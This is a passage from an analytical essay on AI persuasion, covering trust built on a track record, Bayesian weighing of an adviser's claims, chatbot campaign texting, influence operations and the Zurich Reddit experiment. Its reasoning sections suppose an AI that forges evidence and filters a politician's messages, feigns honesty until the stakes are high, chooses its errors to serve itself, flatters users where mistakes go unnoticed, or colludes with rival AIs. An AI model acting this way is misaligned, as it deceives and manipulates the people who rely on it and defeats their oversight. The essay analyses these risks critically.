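The example also mixes several causes. The forged report is message content, and the emails give a false impression of popularity. A source's past reliability is only one of the eight influences on belief that the essay lists, alongside the opinions of colleagues, repeated exposure and self-interest. To isolate the effect of the record, the AI would have to make the accusation and offer nothing else.

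The essay also doesn't report any experiment. One reader responded with a real case in which British police banned Israeli football fans from a match, citing an earlier visit by their team that an AI had invented. The case shows that officials sometimes act on an AI's claim without checking it, but they may have done so because they were in a hurry rather than because the AI had been right before.

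### Trust that starts with checkable answers

An ordinary product could reach a similar position without any plan to deceive. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the GPT-3 era, describes an assistant that gives someone correct and relevant information about daily life, on matters where the person can tell whether it is right. The person then starts to trust it more than friends on questions where they can't tell, and lets it summarize the news. The author gave a 30 percent chance that such an assistant would become technically possible at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans, and called that number very made up.

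According to the essay, a trusted adviser would not need to change anyone's mind permanently, only to keep people coming back before the effect of the last conversation wears off. In the 2025 follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, more than half of the effect of a single conversation had faded a month later, but an assistant that someone consults every day could renew the effect as often as necessary. The author suspects that friends and partners already influence people's views far more than brief political messages do, but concedes that good data on this are hard to find.

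### Whom people copy

Deferring to someone with a good record is a very old habit. A newcomer to a fishing village can learn by trial and error or copy whoever catches the most fish. Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, argued that natural selection favoured people who could compare potential teachers and copy the most successful. Learners also flatter and defer to a good teacher to stay close to them, and other people can use that deference as a sign of whom to copy.

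*Prestige-biased cultural learning* (Chudek, Heller and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes three habits that follow from this theory. People with a skill bias judge a teacher's competence by watching the work. People with a success bias look for accumulated signs of achievement, such as wealth or unusually large yams. People with a prestige bias learn from whoever receives the most attention or deference. A chatbot user does something similar when she checks the chatbot's arithmetic, reads that it came top in a test, or notices that all her colleagues use it. She can follow her colleagues without the time or subject knowledge that checking the arithmetic takes, but doing so helps only if they had a good reason for their choice.

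Even small children show a prestige bias. Chudek and colleagues showed 23 three- and four-year-olds a film in which two bystanders watched one adult play with a toy for ten seconds and ignored another adult. The odds of a child learning from an adult were 2.37 times as high if the bystanders had watched her, though with so few children the true figure could be anywhere from 1.22 to 4.58.

Adults seem to use prestige mainly when they lack better information. In *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige in an online social learning task* (Brand, Heap and colleagues, 2020), 269 people took a live online quiz in groups of up to ten. Each of its 100 questions had two possible answers, and on any question a player could choose "Ask Someone Else" and use another player's answer. A final score above 85 percent earned a $20 bonus.

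During the first 40 questions, players in two of the three conditions could see each other's scores when deciding whom to copy, while players in the third saw only random identification numbers. For the other 60 questions, players chose which of two kinds of information to see. Those offered a choice between the earlier scores and the number of times each player had been copied preferred the scores. Those offered a choice between the copying counts and random numbers preferred the counts if earlier copiers had based their choices on scores, but showed no clear preference for them if earlier copiers had seen only random numbers.

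Once players had this information, they nearly always followed it, copying the highest scorer 94 percent of the time and the most-copied player 98 percent of the time. But they seldom asked for help. In the last 60 questions, they asked 15 percent of the time when scores were available and 13.5 percent when they had a useful measure of prestige, compared with 9 percent when they had neither. Of the 225 people who finished, 68 never copied anyone. Average scores were similar in all three conditions, between 67 and 70 percent.

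The argument about AI depends on people coming to defer, so this reluctance counts against it. But a player who wrongly ignored a better player lost only one point, whereas the politician's state lost $40 million. The quiz also involved no persuasion in the usual sense, because nobody argued for an answer. It shows that a record can influence people without any message content, but not how that influence compares with the influence of a good argument.

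Programming contests offer evidence from a setting where people could see the quality of what they were copying. *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2020) analysed 19 contests that the software company MathWorks ran between 1998 and 2012, with 1,964 participants and 45,793 valid entries. The contest website published every entry's code, score and author, so anyone could find the best solution by its score and reuse the code.

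Reputation seems to have mattered anyway. The researchers measured an entry's influence, on a scale from 0 to 1, by how closely other people's later entries resembled it. After accounting for scores, they found that entries that had not taken the lead were 0.135 points more influential if their author had led the same contest with another entry. Authors who had led only in a different contest had an advantage of 0.120 points over people who had never led.

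These differences may overstate the effect of reputation, because nobody assigned reputations at random. Contestants who took the lead tended to stay close to the best existing entry, which many others were also copying, so later entries could resemble the leaders' entries without being copied from them. Leaders may also have written clearer code that was easier to adapt. Still, people who had led only elsewhere had an advantage, as one would expect if contestants remembered good players, and participants told the researchers that they did.

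Copying successful people is useful but has limits. *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* describes a tournament between learning strategies in which most of the winning strategies combined this copying with individual learning.

### Does a record carry over to other subjects?

A chatbot's success with tax returns can help it argue for a congestion charge only if people carry their trust from one subject to the other. Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan (2021), in *Trusting the experts*, tested this by repeating the quiz with 397 people and tracking prestige separately for geography, art history, languages and estimating weights. Players strongly preferred to copy someone whom others had copied on the same topic. When they could choose only between prestige from a different topic and a random number, they preferred the prestige. But they then copied on 7 percent of questions, compared with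 14 to 20 percent in the other conditions.

This caution was sensible, because knowing one subject was often only a weak sign of knowing another. Players' art history scores in the first and second rounds had a correlation of 0.71, but the correlation between geography scores in the first round and weights scores in the second was only 0.29. The players had tried every topic themselves, which probably helped them judge how far skill in one extended to another. Someone who has never studied transport economics may find it harder to tell how much a person's skill with tax returns means they know about it.

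### How much a good record should count

Believing an adviser with a good record is often reasonable. Bayes' rule, the standard method in probability theory for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how strongly a listener should believe the adviser.

Suppose an adviser has answered 20 questions that the listener could check and got 19 right. The listener started with a uniform prior, meaning that they considered every level of reliability from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. After *s* right answers out of *n*, the adviser's expected reliability is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which here is 20/22, or about 91 percent. This is a little below the adviser's score of 95 percent because, with so few questions, luck may have helped.

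The adviser now makes a claim that the listener had thought 10 percent likely, and gives no argument for it. If its reliability is the same whether a claim is true or false, it affirms true claims 20 times in 22 and false ones 2 times in 22. Out of 1,100 such claims, 110 would be true and 990 false. The adviser would affirm 100 of the true ones and 90 of the false ones. Since 100 of the 190 claims it affirms are true, the listener should now consider this one about 53 percent likely. An adviser with a reliability of 50 percent would affirm 55 of the true claims and 495 of the false ones. Only 55 of the 550 claims it affirmed would be true, so the listener's estimate would stay at 10 percent.

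Odds make it easy to add the strength of an argument. A probability of 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9, and the rule becomes

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × *R* × *A*.

*R* stands for the record and is the adviser's expected reliability divided by its expected error rate. It is 10 for the adviser with 19 right answers. *A* stands for the argument and measures how many times more likely the listener would be to hear an argument this good if the claim were true than if it were false. An argument that anyone could make equally well for a false claim has an *A* of 1 and should not change the listener's belief.

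These are the resulting probabilities for a claim that began at 10 percent:

| | No argument (*A* = 1) | Fair argument (*A* = 3) | Strong argument (*A* = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of 50 percent (*R* = 1) | 10% | 25% | 53% |
| 19 right out of 20 (*R* = 10) | 53% | 77% | 92% |

A strong argument from an adviser with no useful record is as persuasive as a bare assertion from an adviser with a good record. The rule therefore favours neither content nor record, and their influence depends on how well a listener can judge each. The regular user may be unable to tell a fair argument about road pricing from a strong one, but she can remember how often the chatbot was right. This resembles Petty and Cacioppo's prediction that people rely on cues about the speaker when they cannot follow the arguments.

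The calculation also suggests that making many claims can conflict with building a good record. In the most persuasive combination that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2025, nearly 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate. An adviser that got 14 of 20 checkable questions right would have an *R* of only about 2, and its endorsement would raise a claim's probability from 10 percent to 19 percent. A chatbot that wins one argument by making many doubtful claims could be less persuasive in the next if the user checks some of them.

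A persuader needs a longer record to make a very surprising claim believable. If the listener thought a claim only 1 percent likely, a record of 19 right answers out of 20 would raise that estimate to 9 percent, while 199 out of 200 would raise it to about 50 percent. This fits the essay's prediction that a trusted AI could convince people of slightly outlandish things more easily than of absurd ones.

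### When evidence is not independent

Multiplying *R* by *A* is correct only if the record and the argument are independent evidence. Among true claims, and likewise among false ones, the quality of the argument must not depend on whether the adviser has judged the claim correctly, but it often does. For example, if an AI has misread a report, both its conclusion and its argument may rest on that misreading. In the extreme case, the argument adds nothing to the assertion, and the listener who raised the probability from 53 percent to 77 percent has counted the same evidence twice.

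The politician faces the same problem on a larger scale, since in the essay six other sources support the accusation and all of them trace back to the AI. If each source alone would double the odds, six independent sources would multiply the odds by 64 and raise the probability from 10 percent to 88 percent. If all six repeat one source, they should raise it only to 18 percent. The politician could weigh each report correctly and still badly overestimate their combined weight by treating them as independent.

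### When a good record misleads

The figure of 53 percent is also right only if the adviser is as reliable on the new question as it was on the old ones. The user can check a tax calculation against a letter from the tax office, but she can't check in a comparable way whether a congestion charge is fair or a colleague is loyal. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the adviser is as reliable on such questions, and that otherwise it would be right only half the time. Its expected reliability then falls from 91 percent to about 70, and its endorsement should raise her confidence in a claim from 10 percent to 21 percent instead of 53.

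There is reason to expect such a gap in AI systems because developers can train a model on users' feedback, and users can penalize a wrong answer only when they notice it. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes a future in which assistants give accurate answers where mistakes are easy to spot and tell people what they want to hear everywhere else. Such an assistant would have an excellent record, but users could infer almost nothing from it about the quality of its political advice, even if nobody had intended to mislead anyone.

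An adviser that deliberately stays honest until the stakes are high is a harder problem. Economists have studied the incentive to do this. In *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020), a long-lived player announces what it intends to do and then acts, facing a series of opponents who each care only about the present. An honest player always does what it announced, while an opportunistic one can do something else. Under certain conditions, a patient player can secure a high payoff by building a reputation for honesty, so an opportunist may have good reason to behave honestly for a long time.

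Suppose the politician thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the AI is an opportunist of this kind, which answers ordinary questions as well as an honest AI but would accuse the longtime adviser whether or not he was guilty. Its accusation should then raise the probability of disloyalty from 10 percent to 36 percent instead of 53. More good answers to ordinary questions would not reduce the politician's suspicion of the AI, because both kinds of AI would give them. Even after thousands of answers without a mistake, the accusation could not make disloyalty more than 53 percent likely, because there would still be a 10 percent chance of hearing it if the adviser were innocent.

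The politician in the essay doesn't consider this possibility. Because he has no suspicion, a long enough flawless record would bring him close to certainty. He differs from a suspicious person in what he believed about the AI's motives before it answered anything, and a record of ordinary advice cannot correct that belief if it is wrong. This is why source credibility includes honesty as well as competence.

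A dishonest adviser doesn't have to rely on one large lie either. *Dynamic Deception* (2016) analyses games in which a player has private information and others observe its conduct imperfectly. Such a player is tempted to use up its advantage gradually. For example, a user who expects an AI to be wrong once in 20 answers would notice nothing unusual if it chose those mistakes to serve its own purposes.

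### Objections and replies

People are less protected against manipulation by an adviser that has spent a year earning their trust, or by a partner or friend, than by a stranger. Many people doubt that anyone can be talked into beliefs that go against their own interests, and *Risks from AI persuasion* offers an evolutionary reason for that doubt: our ancestors gained from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so there should be few easy ways to control people. That argument applies to brief contact with people one has no reason to trust.

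*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* also replies that an AI can usually present a false claim as serving the listener's interests. A politician who fears betrayal has a motive to believe the accusation, and the AI can add that acting on it will help with re-election. This is plausible for the example but would not work for every claim, since an AI would have much more trouble convincing the same politician to resign.

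Another objection is that somebody will expose the lie, since the accused adviser will defend himself and a rival AI might find the forged report. The author replies that the AI decides which messages the politician sees and how to summarize them, so the defence may never arrive or may look like one complaint against a mass of evidence. To show that false beliefs survive correction, the author cites how long tobacco executives maintained that smoking was safe. The example is weak, because the executives had a financial reason to say so whatever their advisers told them.

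The author is less confident in the reply about rival AIs, which might collude or lack access to the relevant documents. If two of them argued in front of the politician, he might trust both less, side with one, or dismiss the disagreement as a routine error. Much of the argument therefore depends on the assumption that no independent source can object, and whether one can depends partly on how governments set up their systems.

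Trust might also collapse after a few mistakes. In the Bayesian model, the damage depends on the length of the AI's record. After 19 right answers out of 20, one more error lowers the probability of the 10 percent claim from 53 percent to 43. After 199 out of 200, it drops only from 92 percent to 88. But this holds only if every error is honest. If the politician caught the AI forging a report, he would learn something about its motives, and hundreds of good answers would no longer reassure him. Experiments that show people an AI's right and wrong answers could test whether real users respond to mistakes as they should under the model.

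A critic commenting on the essay compared AI with human technical advisers, who also have biases and often exaggerate threats from their own field. Politicians sometimes trust these advisers too much, the critic argued, but this has not destroyed any democracy, and few people would call the advisers extremely persuasive. The author answered that a human expert can influence only a few decision-makers, who still mostly judge for themselves whether the advice is true. An AI might advise every decision-maker at once and also summarize the documents they would use to check its advice.

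The critic accepted that people would be strongly tempted to defer to AI systems as capable as those the author had in mind, but objected to calling this persuasion, since the argument hardly depends on the AI being good at persuading. The definition of persuasive effect used here includes any change in belief, whatever produced it. Still, the critic's point implies that an AI could argue no better than an average person, do poorly against debaters in front of strangers, and yet have great influence over people who had relied on it for years.

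## The case that reach limits both, and the evidence from real campaigns

Both people in the congestion-charge example listened to the chatbot, but if a campaign texts the same argument to 10,000 residents, most will ignore it. Better evidence and a better reputation don't help a message that people ignore, so experiments that begin once someone is listening leave out getting their attention, which may be the hardest part of persuasion.

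Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that chatbots change minds in experiments but calls this the easy part. He thinks getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that AI's success in studies has not carried over to real politics.

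Tadepalli points out that people in experiments volunteer their attention to long conversations full of information. He adds that they probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly, and that they trust the AI by default. Only the point about attention concerns reach. If participants trust the AI more than voters would, that difference in source credibility supports the view that beliefs about the speaker matter. The point about weak beliefs is less convincing, since people may join a paid study for the money, and chatbots also moved supporters of Harris and Trump in the 2024 experiments, though only by a few points.

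### Few voters reply

During the 2026 midterm campaign, some American candidates used AI to hold text conversations with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts and that about 400 recipients, or 1.7 percent, had a back-and-forth conversation with the chatbot. Suppose each conversation had an effect of 10 points, close to the average in the large 2025 experiments, and that nobody else changed their mind. The average effect on everyone Parsi texted would then be

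1.7 percent × 10 points = 0.17 points.

Doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would raise this to 0.34 points. Getting one recipient in ten to talk, with no improvement in persuasiveness, would raise it to 1 point.

A larger operation had a similar response rate. Vector Political, a Democratic consultancy, told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million texts and held over 35,000 conversations, a rate of about 1.2 percent. It also said that 10 to 20 percent of the people who reply keep texting for at least an hour. Tadepalli attributes that last figure to the campaign with the 1.7 percent response rate, but it comes from the consultancy, which sells the service. An hour of texting can also include long gaps.

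The people who reply to the chatbot may differ from those who don't. If they are mostly supporters, the chatbot can change few minds, although it might still get them to vote, much as AI got people who already agreed with a petition to sign it. But Jessica Alter, who co-founded the Democratic-aligned group Tech for Campaigns, argued that chatbots may reach people who would not talk to a stranger at the door.

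A low response rate shrinks AI's advantage over human canvassers but doesn't remove it, because canvassers have trouble getting attention too. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* estimated the cost of persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching people, at $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods. With $1 million, a campaign could therefore persuade 13,000 to 21,000 voters by chatbot, compared with 10,000 by traditional methods.

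A chatbot makes the conversation much cheaper, but a campaign still has to pay to get voters to talk. Suppose it spends $40 to get one voter to talk and another $10 on a canvasser's time. Replacing the canvasser with a chatbot that costs almost nothing would save only about $10 of the $50. PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* reports that political chatbots currently have much less effect than they could because it is hard to get many people to talk to them.

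### When the other side replies

Most persuasion experiments let participants hear only one side, but a rival campaign can buy the same technology. CBS News reported that in the 2024 experiments, chatbots that discussed policy moved Trump supporters nearly 4 points towards Harris and Harris supporters 2.3 points towards Trump. If both campaigns had reached equal numbers of each other's supporters, most of this movement would have cancelled out, leaving an average shift of less than 1 point towards Harris across everyone they reached.

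This protection depends on both sides having similar reach. A local ballot measure may have a well-funded campaign on one side and almost nobody on the other. A covert operation may also get no reply because its opponents don't know it exists.

### The 2026 midterm elections

Tadepalli looks for the effect of AI persuasion in the midterm results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements but acknowledged that the advertisements were not very effective. Republicans did about 90 percent of the spending and lost heavily. Tadepalli reasons that effective advertisements should have produced a late swing to the Republicans that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

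This is some evidence against a very large effect, but it can't rule out a modest one. If the advertisements gained the Republicans half a point and other causes lost them four and a half, the polling error would have been the same. The polls would also have picked up any effect the advertisements had earlier in the campaign, so that effect would not have appeared as a late swing.

The advertisements also have little in common with the conversations in the experiments. Hindustan Times' *AI is disrupting the art of campaigning* describes one that depicts a Senate candidate in a dress, singing about transgender children. AI makes such a video cheaper to produce, but the video can't answer a viewer's objection or supply a relevant fact. Its failure is therefore very weak evidence about how well a chatbot could persuade a voter who was willing to talk.

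### What influence operations used AI for

An influence operation tries to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations that used ChatGPT. It rates the operations on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far their material has spread. Category One means activity on one platform with no sign that it spread further. Category Three means activity on several platforms, with some sign that real audiences picked it up.

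OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers an operation that promoted a dubious research institute. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers two more, and CoinGape's *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations* gives separate ratings for the two halves of the Iranian one:

| Operation | Main use of ChatGPT | Known audience | Category |
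|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian comments | Batches of social media comments | Little engagement | 2 |
| International Burke Institute (Russia) | Posts promoting the institute's website | Low views; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low 3 |
| Iranian fake journalists | Editing and pitching articles | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 |
| "Dark Clark" (Russia) | Internal reports | Public comment by politicians in several countries | 5 |

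Much of this AI use was office work. The Russian operators behind Dark Clark mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT edited status reports for a user associated with Chinese law enforcement but refused to help him plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. None of these uses resembles the long one-to-one conversations that work well in experiments, so a campaign's poor result is weak evidence that such conversations would fail.

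Tadepalli calls the operations "hilariously ineffective", and his example is OpenAI's first report, in which none of the five operations scored above Category Two. That description no longer fits every operation. OpenAI announced Dark Clark, the first operation it had placed in Category Five, almost six weeks before Tadepalli's essay appeared.

But Dark Clark got its audience from real schools and journalists, and its success had little to do with AI persuading anyone. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes one case in which the operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked some schools into holding activities about Ukraine. These featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported on one event, the story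 reached the Polish press, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning the entry of people who professed support for Bandera.

OpenAI found the same pattern more widely. Campaigns that placed stories in established media appeared to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. An article gains readers, and probably some trust, from the outlet that publishes it. Reach therefore depends partly on apparent success, because a persuader who has a good reputation, or can borrow one, gets attention more easily.

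The ratings also don't directly measure belief. A false story that a million people read and reject would rank above one that convinced 500 people in a private group. OpenAI's reports are good evidence that most operations had little reach, but they can't show how persuasive the material was to the people who saw it.

### Reaching voters through their own questions

When voters ask a chatbot about the election themselves, a campaign can reach them without getting them to answer a text. The American Association of Political Consultants found that at least 38 percent of voters had received election information from an AI search summary, according to Hindustan Times. Campaigns have therefore started trying to influence the websites that chatbots draw on.

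Some of this is harmless. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for a transit board in the Denver area who found that chatbots did not recognize the election he was running in. He posted his profile on Ballotpedia, an election reference site, and got his opponents to do the same so that voters who asked would at least learn it was happening.

Other efforts are less open. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) discusses the Ballot Brief, a website one man built with AI to influence chatbots' answers about the midterms. In tests by the Washington Post, ChatGPT cited the site in 22 percent of its answers to election questions and Microsoft's Copilot in 75 percent. Anthropic's Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofits, but frequently linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of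 tests.

This route gets around much of the problem that Simon and Tadepalli describe, because the voter has already decided to pay attention. It also lets an unknown website benefit from the chatbot's reputation. A user who has had a year of good advice on tax and boilers might ask about the congestion charge and receive an answer based on a page that one of the campaigns wrote. But the Post's tests counted citations, which may support nothing more than the date of an election, and didn't measure how many voters changed their minds.

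### The Reddit experiment

The main counterexample to the claim that AI persuades only in paid studies comes from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People there post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, then award a "delta" to replies that change their view. In *Can AI Change Your View?*, researchers at the University of Zurich reported that AI-written comments earned deltas far more often than human ones.

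Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers used their accounts to comment on 1,061 posts, randomly assigning each post to one of three methods. The first gave the models only the post. The second added the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a separate model had guessed from up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments. The third used a model the researchers had trained on comments that earned deltas. For each post, the AI drafted 16 replies, another model compared them in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner.

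| Source of the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with personal details | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI with the post only | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

Nobody paid the posters to read these comments, so the result counts against the idea that AI persuasion depends on paid participants. But the posters had asked strangers to challenge them, which gave them a reason to read the replies, and they were almost as sure to pay attention as participants in a laboratory. People who have just invited counterarguments are also probably easier to persuade than people who receive an unwanted text about the same subject.

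The gap between 17 percent and 3 percent exaggerates the difference between AI and people, because the human figure covers ordinary direct replies to posts, including hasty ones, while the AI posted only the best of 16 drafts. The researchers also compared the AI with experienced users who had earned at least 30 deltas. The version without personal details had a higher success rate than about 96 percent of them. Those users chose which posts to answer, so this comparison was not randomized either.

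A delta also differs from the measures of persuasion used in other experiments. It records that a poster's view changed in some way, but not how far or whether it would have changed anyway. The researchers discarded posts that later disappeared from the forum, which left 478 of the original 1,061. If posters were more likely to delete a discussion after a particular kind of reply, losing more than half the sample could have distorted the results.

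The experiment was also a serious breach of research ethics. The researchers did not ask users for consent or tell them they were arguing with an AI, and they profiled some users from their posting history. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, a researcher checked every comment for harmful content, and the team planned to tell the forum afterwards, but users still had no chance to refuse. The results remain unpublished apart from an extended abstract.

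The AI accounts also used invented identities, so it is impossible to tell how much of their success came from their arguments. A comment on teachers' pay, for example, might claim twenty years in the classroom and then describe how a bonus scheme divided the staff. The story is part of the message, because it offers evidence about what such schemes do. The claim to be a teacher makes the commenter seem more competent and the story believable. The researchers varied how the AI produced its replies. To separate the effect of the argument from that of the identity, they would have had to post the same argument with and without the claimed identity, assigning the versions at random.

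The accounts also gained standing, collecting more than 10,000 points of comment karma, Reddit's measure of reputation. Anyone who checked an account's karma would have seen approval that users had really given to an invented person. The researchers report that no user raised the possibility that AI had written the comments.

### How campaigns imitate success

Invented identities are one of several ways to look successful without a record. The International Burke Institute claimed a wide range of famous experts, including Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. OpenAI reviewed 36 articles that the institute's website linked to its experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. The site attributed one article on migration to an Australian professor of food science. OpenAI describes this as an effort to "manufacture authority". Because the effort used genuine scholarship,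 this case also mixes credentials with content.

Good experimental evidence shows that a respected name can change beliefs, as Hovland and Weiss found with Robert Oppenheimer's. More recent experiments have put expert labels on chatbots. The students in the older study already knew who Oppenheimer was, but few readers have probably heard of the Burke Institute, which may be why its operators borrowed famous names. The institute's posts drew few views, so even convincing credentials had little chance to work.

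False popularity is easier to produce. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes a case from February 2026 in which six X accounts posted comments that matched a batch from a single ChatGPT account. Readers could mistake these comments for the independent opinions of six people. Tadepalli notes that several of the earliest operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

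Experiments show that people follow signs of popularity. When players in Brand and colleagues' quiz used copying counts to choose whom to copy, they nearly always followed the counts. But those counts were real, and the questions had correct answers, so the quiz can't show whether fake comments change political opinions. Fake approval also has to reach an audience to persuade anyone, and the Iranian operation's comments apparently did not reach one.

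Some operations also exaggerate their influence. Dark Clark's operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for even if they had not been involved, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. According to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*, internal reports used misleading calculations to overstate the campaigns' effectiveness.

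These claims were probably meant for the superiors or clients who decided whether the work should continue. Like the politician in the earlier example, they depend on an adviser's account of its own results. If they believed the claims, the operation's apparent success persuaded them, but not the voters it was meant to influence. Boasts about a powerful operation may also make the public distrust an election, but evidence that operators deceive their employers doesn't establish that. For researchers, the practical lesson is to treat an operation's own figures as advertising until someone else has confirmed them.

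### Why missing evidence is weak evidence

If a cheap chatbot campaign could move a whole electorate by 10 points, candidates would have noticed by now. The lack of any such result is good evidence against the most dramatic predictions, but much weaker evidence against effects of a point or less, which could still decide a close race.

The evidence on covert operations is incomplete, partly because they try to stay hidden. OpenAI can examine the accounts that use its own products, but operators can instead run an open model on private computers. The operations OpenAI catches may also be the careless ones. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told KJZZ that the Russian operators had used AI as a shortcut and that this helped get them caught. A more careful group might have left fewer traces and reached more people.

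Small effects are hard to detect even when nobody hides them. Suppose one in ten of the 400 people who talked to Parsi's chatbot changed their vote. That would be 40 votes, or 0.17 percent of everyone he texted. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, an experiment would need roughly 1.3 million voters who received a text and as many who did not. Together, the two groups would outnumber the residents of West Virginia, who total fewer than 2 million.

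Most real campaigns contact everyone they hope to persuade, so they have no control group to show how those people would have voted otherwise. The Reddit experiment randomly assigned posts to different AI methods but had no untreated group. Other field research addresses related questions. For example, *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) studied AI misinformation and its relation to trust in news, not whether an AI could persuade people of a position.

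A campaign could get much better evidence by waiting until people reply, then randomly assigning half to the persuasive chatbot and half to one that discusses a neutral topic, such as how to find a polling station. This avoids studying a million people who never respond. If Vector had done this with its 35,000 conversations, and a quarter of the people had answered a later survey, it would have had about 4,400 people in each group, enough to detect a difference of about 3 percentage points in how the groups planned to vote. Multiplying the result by the share of voters who reply would give the effect on everyone the campaign texted, provided the text itself changed nobody's mind.

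## Does the same message persuade more under a different name?

Suppose a campaign could publish the same case for a congestion charge under the name of a chatbot, a transport economist or a neighbour. If only the content of a message matters, the name should make no difference. If people follow persuaders who seem competent, the case should win more support under the economist's name than under the neighbour's.

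Neither view predicts all the results of experiments that change the name on a message. In most of them, people who know they are dealing with an AI change their minds about as much as people who don't. Putting a human name on the message sometimes makes it more persuasive, though it had the opposite effect in one set of studies. The clearest drop came when people were warned that the AI favoured the other political party, which reduced the AI's persuasive effect by about a quarter.

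### An expert, a chatbot and a fellow respondent

Goel's experiment, *Artificial Influence?*, involved 1,690 Americans who each held at least one false or unsupported belief, for example that widespread fraud marred the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT-4o argued against the belief in every conversation, but it was labelled as either ChatGPT, an expert on the topic, or a fellow survey respondent who disagreed.

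Certainty fell under all three labels, and 29 percent of participants switched to the accurate version of the belief. Compared with the fellow-respondent label, the expert label reduced certainty significantly more, but the ChatGPT label did not.

ChatGPT's name therefore had no clear advantage over that of a stranger with no credentials. This counts against the idea that chatbots persuade because people regard them as unusually objective or well informed. Participants' ratings of how objective and knowledgeable AI is also did not predict how well the ChatGPT label worked. Hostility to intellectuals did not weaken the effect of the expert label either.

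The same model argued with everyone but persuaded people more when it was presented as an expert, which supports the view that persuasion depends partly on who the persuader appears to be. The experiment may even understate the effect of apparent expertise, because a "fellow respondent" who can recall the details of election audits within seconds soon seems well informed too. That would narrow the gap between the labels.

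Goel concluded that the strength of the content may matter more than who seems to deliver it, while the study's abstract ends by emphasizing the "much stronger appeal" of human experts. Both descriptions fit the results, because the model persuaded people under every label but persuaded them more when it was labeled a human expert. The abstract gives no figure for how much the expert label added.

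### The same model as an AI or an expert

Boissin and colleagues recruited 506 people who believed a conspiracy theory and 449 who held some other belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Each had a two-round conversation with GPT-4o, which argued against the belief. The researchers told some participants that GPT-4o was an AI and others that it was an expert, and also varied whether it wrote in a human-sounding style.

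Confidence fell by 10 points among the conspiracy believers and by 5 points among the others. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference, alone or in combination.

People may not have believed the label, since "expert" does not necessarily mean a human. When the researchers asked those in the expert group about the conversation afterwards, 45 percent wrote about their partner as a person, 21 percent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding the suspicious participants did not change the result. More people dropped out of the expert group than the AI group (47.5 against 42.7 percent), but the result also held when the researchers assumed that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind.

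Boissin leaves open the possibility that sources matter in other settings. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) quotes her as saying that the label was "not a limiting factor" in this setting, and reports that her team plans to test the AI as an adversary or a source people distrust.

### Do the two results conflict?

The two studies seem to disagree about whether an expert label helps, but they compared it with different labels. *Artificial Influence?* compared the expert and ChatGPT labels separately with a fellow-respondent label. Boissin and colleagues compared the expert label with an AI label and had no fellow-respondent label.

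An invented example shows how both results could come from the same listeners. Suppose certainty falls by 10 points when the message is labeled as coming from a fellow respondent, 12 when it is labeled as coming from ChatGPT and 14 when it is labeled as coming from an expert, and that every comparison has a margin of error of 3 points. The 4-point difference between the expert and the fellow respondent is statistically significant, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 to 7. ChatGPT differs from each of the others by 2 points, with an interval from −1 to 5, so neither difference is significant. A researcher who compared only the expert and ChatGPT would report no significant difference, even though the expert label lowered certainty by 2 points more.

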